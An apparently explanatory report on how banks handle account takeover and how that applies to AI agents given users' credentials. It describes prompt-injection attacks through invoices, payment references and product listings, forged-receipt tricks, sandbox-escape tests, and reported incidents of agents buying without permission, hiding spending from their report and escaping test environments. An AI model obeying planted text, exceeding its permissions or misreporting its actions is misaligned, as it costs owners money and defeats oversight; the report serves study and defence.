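# Bank account-takeover response as a model for AI agents that misuse their own users' accounts

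## What is account takeover, and how can an AI agent do it to its own user?

Account takeover happens when someone other than the owner gains control of an existing account and uses it without permission. In banking, that person is usually a thief. Banks routinely respond by stopping further payments, trying to get the money back, working out who bears the loss and returning control to the owner.

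An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as logging in or paying, on someone's behalf. Some bank customers now give agents their passwords, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). An agent with a password can make transfers that its user never wanted. These may look just like theft on a bank statement, but much of what banks do after a theft assumes that the owner didn't give the thief access, and here the owner did give the agent access.

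### How a takeover works

The Federal Reserve's *What Is Account Takeover Fraud?*, part of a toolkit the US central bank released in 2026, lists three defining characteristics. The access is unauthorized. The criminal exploits the bank's trust in a customer whose identity it has already checked, so a request for a new card or a change of phone number looks routine. And the criminal intends to commit fraud by extracting value before the bank or the customer notices. Account takeover targets an existing account, whereas in identity theft, a related crime, the criminal uses the victim's details to do something new, such as taking out a loan in the victim's name.

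An owner's AI agent fits only part of this description. It benefits from the bank's trust in the customer because it works inside the customer's own account. But the owner gave it access, and there may be no fraudulent intent. That is a reason to define takeover by who controls the account and what the owner permitted, rather than by intent.

Criminal account takeover has three phases, which the Federal Reserve's *Understanding Account Takeover Fraud* calls harvest, access and monetize. In the harvest phase, the thief collects credentials. Some thieves phone the victim and pose as the bank. Others build fake login pages, plant software that records keystrokes, or buy data that other criminals stole from a retailer.

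In the access phase, the thief first logs in, often by credential stuffing, in which a script tries stolen usernames and passwords on one site after another. If that fails, the thief may hijack the victim's phone number to intercept security codes. Once inside, the thief checks balances, spending patterns and transaction limits to plan payments that will seem normal. The thief then changes the password and contact details so that the owner can no longer log in or receive warnings.

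Finally, the thief takes the money by wire transfer, online purchases or linking the account to other accounts and wallets. The money often passes through money mules, people who move stolen funds through their own accounts, knowingly or not.

The toolkit illustrates how the phases fit together with an example in which an online retailer leaks the email address and password of a customer named Mona. Two weeks later, a thief named Jason buys the data, uses AI tools to generate thousands of username and password combinations, and tries them on hundreds of banking sites until he gets into Mona's account. He replaces her phone number with his own and sends $8,700 to an account he controls. The bank flags the payment as unusually large and texts the number on file to ask whether it is genuine. Jason receives the text and confirms the payment. Mona finds out the next day, when she cannot log in.

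Locking the owner out can expose the thief, because an owner who cannot get in will call the bank. An agent that the owner invited has no need to lock anybody out, so the bank may never get that call. The agent also doesn't need to steal credentials or break in, because the owner provides the credentials voluntarily. The only step left is to move the money.

### Who started the payment?

In an authorized push payment scam, a criminal tricks a person or business into sending money to the criminal's account (PYMNTS, *APP Fraud in Focus as Digital Tools Redefine Prevention Tactics*). The victim starts the payment, whereas in an account takeover someone else does.

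Account takeover and authorized push payment scams can both involve deceiving the customer, but they differ in who makes the payment. The Federal Reserve's *Classifying Account Takeover Fraud Using the FraudClassifier and ScamClassifier* describes a customer, Blake, who gets a text message saying that his debit card is frozen. He types his username and password into a fake bank page, and then the one-time code that his real bank sends him. The criminal, Jane, uses them to log in and transfer a large sum. The payment counts as unauthorized because Jane made it, even though Blake gave away everything she needed. If she had talked Blake into making the transfer himself, it would have been an authorized push payment scam.

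So the classification depends first on whether an authorized or an unauthorized party initiated the payment. That question works well for Jason and Jane, who had no permission to use the account, but poorly for an agent that was allowed to make some payments and then made one its owner hadn't authorized.

### Principals, agents and the companies behind them

An agent acts on behalf of a person or firm called the principal. The term comes from agency law, which developed around human agents such as brokers and buyers. Under the basic rule described in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then has actual authority to do what the principal indicated, including implied authority to do whatever the agent can reasonably understand the task to require.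 For example, an agent told to send a document overnight may choose the courier.

Riedl and Desai extend the example to money. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. Software cannot pay the $50, so the loss has to fall on the principal, the bank, whoever received the money, or the agent provider (the company that supplies the agent to the principal).

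The agent's provider has interests of its own. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within the limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty.

Payments by agents also differ from autopay, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks. Autopay follows a fixed rule, such as paying the electric bill on the 15th. An agent is given a goal, such as paying bills in whatever order best suits the customer's finances, and chooses the payments itself. The customer authorizes the payments in advance, subject to conditions, and takes no part when they are made. The bank may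 have a good record of a payment without knowing what the conditions were.

### Three ways to let an agent in

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password. The agent then logs in as the owner and can do whatever that login allows until the owner changes the password. Most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves, according to Mills, but this is hard to enforce. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a customer authorized an agent or the agent got in some other way.

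A token is a digital key that belongs to one piece of software, carries limited permissions and can be canceled separately. For example, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, US users on free and paid plans can connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. The Next Web reported that ChatGPT can then see balances and transactions but not full account numbers, and that it cannot change anything in the accounts. Users can disconnect at any time, and OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Most large banks have accepted this kind of read-only access or are moving toward it. An agent with such a token could still do the thief's reconnaissance, but it could not send the money.

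The third way is to issue a card credential for the agent alone. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage that also offers a credit card, gives the agent a dedicated virtual card and by default blocks the agent's access to the customer's main card number and other account information. The customer can set a spending limit, require their approval for each purchase, or revoke the card in the *Agentic Credit Card* settings. Fortune (2026) reported that the payment companies Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents. Mastercard has built tokens that link each transaction to an identified agent, which would help establish later who did what.

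These arrangements differ most in how much money the user can lose. A virtual card with a $500 monthly limit puts $500 a month at risk, while a shared password can expose the whole balance and possibly an overdraft or credit line.

### Four cases

In a *stolen login* case, a thief buys the owner's password after a data breach, finds that it also opens the owner's bank account, and sends the money to a money mule. Blake's case belongs in this category too, because he never meant to give his credentials to a criminal. So do cases involving fake agents. The Consumer Bankers Association warns of apps that pose as legitimate payment agents to collect bank logins.

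In prompt injection, an outsider manipulates an agent by putting text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. For example, an owner asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, and one invoice contains hidden text telling any AI that reads it to use a different account number. The agent obeys, and the money goes to whoever planted the text.

Better payment technology does not remove this danger. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for shopping agents, uses digitally signed mandates to protect purchase details from tampering after they are signed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 48 threats to the protocol and notes that the mandates do not protect the messages and tool results that shape the purchase beforehand. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an attack through these inputs, in which instructions hidden in product descriptions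 change how the agent ranks products. The agent then produces a validly signed mandate for something the user did not want, and a bank that checks the signature will find nothing wrong.

Suppose an owner gives an agent access only to pay household bills. The agent overreaches if it finds a better interest rate elsewhere and moves the owner's savings there. No outsider is involved, and the agent may even be pursuing the owner's interests as it understands them, but it does not have permission to move the savings.

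*Mistaken agent.* The owner tells the agent to pay a plumber $200, but the agent pays another payee with a similar name. The agent was trying to do what the owner asked. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an agent that is told to buy five apples and buys five pounds of them, or about 20 apples.

The line between overreach and mistake is not sharp. Riedl and Desai cite a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The bot overreached if its user had asked only for a price comparison, but made a mistake if the user had asked it to buy eggs cheaply. The bank sees the same $31.43 charge in both cases and would have to read the user's instructions to tell the difference.

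| Case | Who let the actor in? | Who intended the payment? | Who gained? | Does the actor still have access afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Nobody; the thief used stolen or tricked credentials | The thief | The thief | Yes, until the bank or the owner changes the login |
| Manipulated agent | The owner let the agent in; the outsider reached it through planted text | The outsider | The outsider | The agent does, and the outsider may be able to steer it again |
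| Overreaching agent | The owner | No person; the agent chose it | Depends on the payment: the payee, the provider or even the owner | Yes, until the owner withdraws it |
| Mistaken agent | The owner | The owner intended a payment, but a different one | Whoever happened to receive it | Yes, until the owner withdraws it |

The manipulated agent is hard to classify. A stranger intended the payment and gained from it, as in theft, but the user gave the agent access, as in the other two agent cases. A rule based only on who handed over the credentials would treat a prompt injection victim like someone whose agent bought the wrong apples, while one based only on who profited would treat the same victim like Mona.

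### One week in an account

Suppose a consumer has a bank account and, in the three agent cases, has given an agent the password. No money has left the account yet, but on Monday the consumer discovers a problem. In the stolen-login case, someone else has the password. In the agent cases, the agent has set up a payee the consumer does not recognize.

On Tuesday $2,000 leaves the account, and on Thursday another $1,500. The owner tells the bank on Friday. On Saturday $1,000 more leaves.

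The payments total $4,500. Of this, $3,500 left the account before the owner reported a problem to the bank, and the last payment went out after the report. The owner had known of a problem for four days before reporting it. In all four cases, the bank's records could show the same three payments from the same account under the same valid login.

After an account takeover, a bank has to stop further payments, recover what it can of the money already sent, decide who bears the remaining loss, and restore the owner's access. Which of these steps depend on the intruder being a stranger rather than the owner's own AI agent?

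A payment is just as hard to get back whoever sent it, but the sender may affect whether the bank notices a problem, which it must do before it can stop or recover anything. Speakers in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks built their fraud and identity defenses for humans, not for agents using a customer's own credentials. Who sent the payment more clearly affects who bears the loss. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a customer who hands credentials to an agent is generally responsible for what follows until the bank learns that the permission has ended. Restoring access also differs, because Mona needed her bank to let her back in, while the owner of a misbehaving agent may never have been locked out but still has to find every way the agent can return.

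## How often do agents misuse accounts that people gave them?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often AI agents move their users' money without permission, or how much the users lose. The evidence consists of laboratory tests, a handful of documented incidents, and press reports about agents in bank accounts. The tests give the most precise numbers, but they don't measure losses.

### What banks have seen

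In October 2026, Mills reported that major US banks were finding agents they had never vetted inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had let the agent in, and Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026) that "in a lot of cases" customers simply give the agent their username or password. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

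The claim about independent action matters most here and is the hardest to check, because banks rarely see users' instructions. An agent that contacts a call center about a fee may have acted on its own, or its user may have told it to get the fee refunded by any reasonable means. Mills's sources said many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so these banks can say little more than that an action looks odd.

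Those sources are all unnamed, and the banks said less on the record. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." That doesn't quite contradict the report, because an agent that a customer asked to check a balance isn't obviously rogue, and Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. A Chase spokesperson said only that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

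Other evidence suggests that banks struggle to recognize agents. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told a conference in June 2026 that he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that Truist's systems would detect that the agents' activity wasn't his, American Banker reported. Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention software, polled 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the US and UK. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that 52% of banks in the poll could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40%. The figure for banks is based on fewer than 200 answers, because banks and financial technology firms together made up only 40% of the sample. The people polled are also potential customers for Darwinium's software.

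It is therefore fairly safe to say that customers are letting agents into their accounts and that banks often fail to notice. It is much less certain whether many of those agents do things their users didn't want.

### Tests of manipulated agents

Researchers can measure misuse that banks cannot see, because in a test they write both the user's instructions and the attack. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes one such test on a banking agent. The planted text is written as a message from the agent's owner, uses the owner's real name, and tells the agent to do the attacker's task before returning to its original one. An agent that obeyed an order to send money this way would pay the attacker and then pay the bills as requested, so the owner might not notice anything wrong until the next bank statement.

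How often an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker wants and how many tries they get. The largest test on payments began as a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people chatted with a payment agent in a simulated bank and tried to make it pay someone its rules did not allow. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In the most informative runs, the agent had permission to pay one to three approved recipients and nobody else.

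The agents paid somebody else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.18%. Five of the 14 models never did so. The runs drew on 790 contest sessions, but all 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of them, and 67 came from a single session. In 112 of the 140, the attacker used a forged receipt, a message made to look as if the bank's verification tool had already approved the recipient. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger from any particular attacker, since most never succeeded and a few found a method that worked repeatedly.

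In one configuration in the same data, agents sent money to someone other than an approved recipient in only 25 of 34,972 runs. They requested a payment in 79.4% of runs, but nearly all of these requests were for properly documented payments to an approved recipient, which the rules told them to process. The 79.4% figure would therefore be misleading as a measure of misuse.

Uchibeke also ran the attacks with a program that checked each payment against the rules before it reached the bank. No forbidden recipient received money in 69,297 runs, though 25,370 of those runs included a successful payment. Uchibeke's company makes this kind of check, but the result isn't surprising, because the program never reads the conversation and so a forged receipt can't affect it. If an attacker talked the agent into paying an approved recipient, the program would still let the payment through.

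These attacks were fixed texts that their writers had no chance to adapt to the 14 models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows that adapting the text matters a lot. It tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting each task with an existing piece of planted text. If that failed, the attacker could revise the text in response to the agent's behavior, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded for four of the seven agents.

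| Model | Original text only | With revisions | With revisions, when the goal was to change something in an app or account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

With revisions, the other three models fell between Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. The last column is the most relevant to banking because a transfer changes an account, while many of the other attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer. All seven models resisted the attacks in the last column better than the others, but the gap between the best and worst models is very large.

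The revisions themselves contributed to the jump, beyond what repetition alone would explain. With 64 attempts on GPT-5.5, at least one succeeded in 65% of tasks. If every attempt had the original 0.49% chance of success, that figure would have been no more than about 27%, since 1 − (1 − 0.0049)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.27.

A criminal who plants text in an invoice usually can't watch how a stranger's agent reacts, which makes the text harder to revise. But the criminal may be able to sign up for the same agent and practice on it. The tests also left out newer models that Uchibeke used, such as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, so the table doesn't show how well the best current agents would resist these attacks.

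Attackers may succeed even more often when no rule forbids what they want the agent to do. *Whispers of Wealth* tested Google's payments protocol and found that the agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials with hidden instructions and in none of the ten without them. Ranking products is a matter of judgment, and a list of approved recipients would not stop this attack if the seller were on it. A second attack, aimed at stored credentials, exposed other customers' data in two of ten trials. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of either attack's success rate. Two successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

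### The payment reference that attacked a chatbot

Some banks now run their own AI agents for customers. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (August 2026) describes a flaw in the chatbot at the security firm's own business bank. The chatbot could look up transactions and add payees. Its answers could include text written by outsiders, and the bank's website did not reliably disable code in those answers before displaying them. This allowed cross-site scripting, an old kind of web flaw that lets an outsider's code run inside a page where the victim is logged in.

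The researchers showed that an outsider could deliver the code in a payment reference, the short note that accompanies a bank transfer. They sent one-cent transfers to their own company's account. When they asked the chatbot about transactions, the code ran and could send requests to the bank as if they came from the customer. An invoice with hidden text also worked.

The demonstration retrieved only the user's email address. To empty the account, an attacker would still have needed to get past the bank's multi-factor authentication, an extra identity check that the researchers describe as the only remaining barrier. To avoid sending many suspicious transfers through a live bank, the researchers also repeated some of the attack's instructions in their own question to the chatbot. Their recording therefore doesn't prove that an innocent question would have triggered the code in the payment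 references, although they say one could. They reported the flaw on July 13, and the bank fixed it two days later.

In this attack, an outsider manipulates the bank's own agent and, if the attack succeeds, controls the customer's session much as they would with a stolen login. The customer never gave an outside agent a password and only asked the bank's agent an ordinary question. Such an attack also needs very little from the victim, since almost anyone who knows an account number can send that account a cent.

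### Agents that exceed their permissions

There is less direct evidence about agents that overreach with no outsider involved. The best measurements come from AI developers and concern computer systems rather than bank accounts. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. In the test, called Siren, a model gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The researchers weaken the sandbox on purpose and place something useful outside it.

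*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a test in which the bait may be a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The test covers 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or give it permission to use what is outside. A bank customer could create a similar situation by asking an agent to pay an urgent bill from an almost empty checking account when the savings password is in a nearby file.

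杨 reported that Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorization in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate was 0.6% to 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. These models still reached or tried to reach outside resources in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

A bank customer loses nothing if an agent only checks whether it can get into a savings account it wasn't given, but may lose a great deal if the agent moves the savings. Unauthorized use fell sharply between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic isn't sure why, though its researchers suspect that training on respecting boundaries helped.

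Clear instructions helped too. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the researchers described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. Adding a tool for reporting security holes and an automatic check on each action reduced unauthorized use to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. An owner who tells an agent "pay these four bills, don't touch the savings, and ask me if there isn't enough money" is probably safer than one who says "make sure the bills get paid," although none of these tests involved a bank.

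The models in Siren ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, and Anthropic cautions against treating the results as real-world probabilities. Actual monitoring found a far lower rate. In a September 2026 system card covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. That rate could still mean up to 100 such actions per million completions, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions on a long task.

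Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's general audits of Mythos 5.2, which were separate from Siren, investigators examined the model's internal workings for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. They linked such awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted in November 2026 under the name cheema, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how, or even in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior. The published rates would be too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and too high if it takes more risks because it believes the situation isn't real.

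### Documented cases

There are few publicly documented cases of an agent spending its user's money without being asked, and most reports of them give little detail. The clearest consumer example comes from InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a second-hand Ukrainian report. A woman had given her agent permission to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned, but not to buy one. The agent overreached by ordering one, paying for it with the refund, and skipping the usual confirmation step.

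In a more worrying case, which involved no customer's money, a research agent at OpenAI spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*). An owner who relies on an agent's own reports would not learn about such a payment until it appeared on a statement, and by then the money might be impossible to recover. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported that ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, escaped its test environment and began mining cryptocurrency. Mining uses computing power that somebody has to pay for, but ROME did not take money from anyone's account.

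The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI AI agent mistakenly transfers entire memecoin holdings* (2026) reports that an agent sent all its memecoins, a speculative kind of cryptocurrency, to someone who had interacted with the project online. The account is brief and doesn't give the coins' value. It also doesn't establish whether the recipient talked the agent into the transfer, which would make this a case of manipulation rather than a mistake. In another case in the InternetUA report, an entrepreneur's agent confused two chats and posted a bank statement to the whole company, but no money moved.

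None of these incidents clearly shows an outsider getting a consumer's agent to send away the consumer's money. The tests suggest this is possible, and perhaps not very hard with some models. There may be no clear cases so far because few people let agents make payments, or because banks record the cases that occur as ordinary fraud or as payments the customer approved.

### Why a test rate is not a loss rate

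A test rate is the chance that an agent misbehaves in the situation the researchers built. Losses also depend on how often that situation arises in real use, how much money the agent can reach and how much the bank blocks or recovers.

Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction to move money 8% of the time, which is about Sonnet 5's rate against a persistent attacker in *BrowseSafe++*. The agent would misdirect about eight payments per million if one invoice in 10,000 contained such an instruction, and about 800 per million if one in 100 did. Nobody has published the real share of invoices with planted text, and it could change quickly if criminals found the method profitable.

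The choice of what to count can have an even larger effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK government hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four break-ins to outside systems, found in a search of about 481 million transcripts. Neither ratio is the chance that a customer's agent will misbehave on a given day.

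Existing fraud statistics don't show how often agents misuse accounts. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by American Banker, but that was before Robinhood launched its agentic credit card in May 2026. To count misuse properly, banks would have to record which payments came from agents, and someone would have to compare each disputed payment with what the user had asked for. The count would still miss users who never notice that the agent passed over a cheaper seller, and it would include some who regret a purchase and blame the agent.

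## How do banks stop and recover stolen payments, and would that work against an agent?

Banks have a much better chance of stopping a stolen payment than of recovering it. Schuster (2026) told a US House subcommittee in *Fighting Fraud on the Front Lines* that recovery rates fall sharply once a thief withdraws the money as cash, converts it to cryptocurrency or moves it abroad. A bank's response is therefore most useful in the first few hours.

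### From the alert to the freeze

The Federal Reserve's *Considerations for Financial Institutions to Prevent and Detect Account Takeover Fraud* gives an example of a bank catching a takeover in progress. An account that normally sends about $1,000 a month wires $15,000 to a new recipient in Eastern Europe. The bank's monitoring system flags payments above $10,000 and payments outside the customer's usual region, and this wire is both. Within 30 minutes, the account sends $5,000 to each of three more new recipients, bringing the total to $30,000 in an hour. The system rates the account as high-risk and can then hold the payments, alert the bank's fraud team and try to reach the customer.

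None of the $5,000 transfers would have triggered the $10,000 rule. They stood out because they went to new recipients in quick succession, right after a suspicious wire. Banks also treat a payment as riskier if the customer logged in from an unfamiliar device or an unusual internet address, or recently changed their phone number.

A hold is a temporary stop on a payment or an account while the bank checks it. Schuster said banks now tend to hold the suspicious payment rather than the whole account, partly because customers may leave if they face too many restrictions. Freezing the whole account can also harm customers. The Federal Reserve's *Account Takeover Fraud* page on the damage from takeovers warns that customers may miss mortgage payments and incur late fees.

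The bank then asks the customer whether the payment is genuine. Mona's bank texted the number on file, which the thief had already changed to his own. The Federal Reserve's guide *Account Takeover Fraud* suggests sending alerts by several contact methods, so that a thief who controls one of them can't keep the warning from reaching the customer.

If the customer says they didn't make the payment, the bank cancels it and suspends online access. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud (ATO)* page tells victims to reset or revoke every credential the intruder may have seen.

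If the money has already left, the bank sends a recall, which asks the receiving bank to return the payment. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) advises victims to request a hold harmless letter at the same time. This is a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if it returns money that the recipient turns out to have had a right to. Without that promise, a bank may hesitate to take money from its own customer just because another bank asks.

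The receiving bank can also freeze the recipient's account. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act helps US banks do so quickly by letting them share customer and transaction data with each other without civil liability. The Treasury's financial crimes bureau has confirmed that this protection covers fraud, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. But Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* notes that small banks complain that larger ones are slow to answer urgent requests.

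The FBI's Recovery Asset Team also sends the transaction details to a designated contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze if a case meets the team's criteria, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*.

One case in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows how much an early freeze can help. In April 2025, criminals tricked a city government office in Oregon into wiring more than $6 million to an account they controlled. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because the FBI team had reported it a month earlier, after a home buyer in Missouri sent it $1.3 million. The receiving bank asked the Oregon bank whether the new wire was genuine, and the Oregon bank then recalled the $6 million.

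### What allows a bank to delay a payment?

The US has no single rule on holding suspicious payments. The main law for wires is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. It requires a bank to accept a customer's payment order only if the bank has expressly agreed to. For most other electronic transfers by consumers, the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable if it fails to carry out a proper instruction in line with the account's terms. A bank that wants to delay suspicious transfers therefore needs terms that allow it.

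Banks face a similar risk with checks. In American Banker's *Banks say hold laws are helping stop elder financial abuse*, Laurel Sykes, chief risk officer at a California bank, said that if she froze funds over suspected fraud, the bank could be liable for wrongly refusing the customer's checks. California had no law protecting banks that place such holds.

At least 26 states have laws that let banks hold suspicious transactions, according to the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Act No. 23 Section 17 Report on Suspicious Transaction Holds* (2026). Most of these laws limit the first hold, usually to between a few days and 15 business days, and some allow extensions of up to 45 business days. North Carolina allows holds of up to 30 days and protects banks from lawsuits if they acted in good faith (PaymentsJournal's *N.C. Banks Can Freeze Some Payments for 30 Days*). In other states,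 banks may lose this protection if they were grossly negligent.

Many of the state laws aim to protect older or vulnerable adults from financial exploitation. The Vermont regulator recommended a broader law covering any customer, but its main example was a branch employee who pauses a withdrawal at the counter. The regulator was still exploring how the power to pause transactions could work for online and mobile payments, the kind an agent makes.

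Two federal bills from June 2026 would fill some of the gaps. The *STOP Senior Fraud Act* (2026) would let banks refuse or delay transactions that may exploit older or vulnerable people. The *STOP Payments Fraud Act of 2026* would give banks more time to make deposited money available when the funds look suspicious. The current deadlines can leave too little time to investigate check and wire fraud, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

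The UK instead has one national power to delay suspicious payments. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) normally require a bank to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have let the bank take until the end of the fourth business day if, by the original deadline, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by "a person other than the payer." The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or another relevant party, such as the police, and must normally tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it.

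In the running example, suppose a bank under these rules received the order for Tuesday's $2,000 payment and became suspicious on Wednesday. It could delay the payment until the following Monday, so the owner's call on Friday would come in time to stop it.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) limits the power further. In the regulator's view, an unusual payment justifies a closer look but isn't necessarily suspicious, and suspicion needs a factual basis. The power covers only payments that the payer authorized, in sterling and within the UK, and it excludes card payments that the merchant initiates. A bank that delays a payment must also cover any interest and charges the delay directly causes, such as a late-payment fee.

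### Recovery by payment type

When a customer disputes a card purchase, the customer's bank can take the money back from the merchant's bank through the card network. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days for this. The merchant can contest the dispute with evidence, such as proof of delivery.

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the US network for payroll, bills and ordinary bank transfers. Its rules depend on whether a company pulls money out of an account or the account holder sends it. If a company pulls money from a consumer's account without permission, the consumer can sign a statement saying so, and the bank can return the debit within 60 calendar days of settlement.

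Thieves who take over an account usually send money out instead, and those payments are harder to undo. The sender or its bank can reverse an ACH payment within five banking days, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. In a fraud case, the sender's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money. The receiving bank has ten banking days to respond, but it may refuse, and the recipient's account may be empty by then.

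A customer can cancel a wire if the bank still has a reasonable chance to act before accepting the order. Once the recipient's bank has accepted it, that bank must normally agree to the cancellation. Even if it agrees, Article 4A allows cancellation only if the order was unauthorized or if the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid too much or paid someone who wasn't entitled to the money.

Instant payments are the hardest to recover. On US networks such as FedNow and RTP, the money arrives within seconds and the payment is final. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but it generally recovers it only if the recipient agrees or the receiving bank blocked the money on arrival.

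According to Schuster, thieves may move stolen money by ACH, then by instant payment, then by wire, because each payment type has its own recall process and no single bank sees the whole route.

### How much money do victims get back?

The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or about $76,500 per complaint. These figures are less precise than they look, because in November 2025 the FBI had already reported more than 5,100 complaints and over $262 million in losses since January. The number of complaints could only have fallen by the end of the year if the FBI counted differently or reclassified some cases.

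The true number of takeovers is probably much higher. The Vermont regulator cites an estimate that seven in ten scam victims report the scam to their financial institution, but only one in 17 reports it to a federal agency.

In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and got banks to freeze $679 million, or 58%. For payments within the US, the rate was 61% ($507 million of $833 million). Subtracting those payments from the totals gives a rate of about 52% for payments abroad.

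A typical takeover victim shouldn't expect a 58% chance of recovery, because freezing money doesn't return it. The figure also combines takeovers with other frauds, especially business email compromise, in which criminals use fake or hacked email accounts to redirect large payments. The average domestic case involved about $233,000, and the team acted on only about four incidents for every 1,000 complaints the FBI received.

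Takeovers are particularly difficult because somebody has to contact every receiving bank before the money moves again. The FBI has seen cases with 50 or more simultaneous ACH payments to different accounts at several banks.

### Would the bank notice an agent?

An agent with the owner's password can pass many of the checks that catch thieves. If it runs on the owner's computer, the bank will recognize the device and the internet address. It also doesn't need to change the phone number on the account. Odd mouse movements or typing might reveal that software is using the account, but banks already struggle to tell agents from users. Many customers also want an agent to pay their bills, so detecting one doesn't show that a payment is wrong.

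The amounts may not help either. The largest payment in the running example was $2,000, far below a $10,000 threshold, and all three payments could go to recipients in the US. A bank could still notice the new payee, or the total if the account usually sends only $1,000 a month. But if an agent has paid the household bills for a few months, its behavior will have shaped what the bank considers normal.

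*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested a fraud detection system for payments by agents. Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, started with about 1.3 million artificial card transactions and added 1,422 simulated agents with spending limits and permitted tasks. The system combined a fraud prediction model with checks on the agent's identity and permissions. It could approve a payment, send it for review or reject it.

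The system caught every payment outside an agent's permitted scope, but only 72% of payments by compromised agents (legitimate agents that an attacker had manipulated or taken over). It approved 27% of the compromised agents' payments outright.

The perfect score for scope violations is less impressive because the system knew what each agent was allowed to do. A bank that sees only a shared password would need the owner's limits in a form it could check, such as a list of approved payees, to do as well. The compromised-agent result is more relevant to banks today, but it also comes from a simulation with no real agents or customers.

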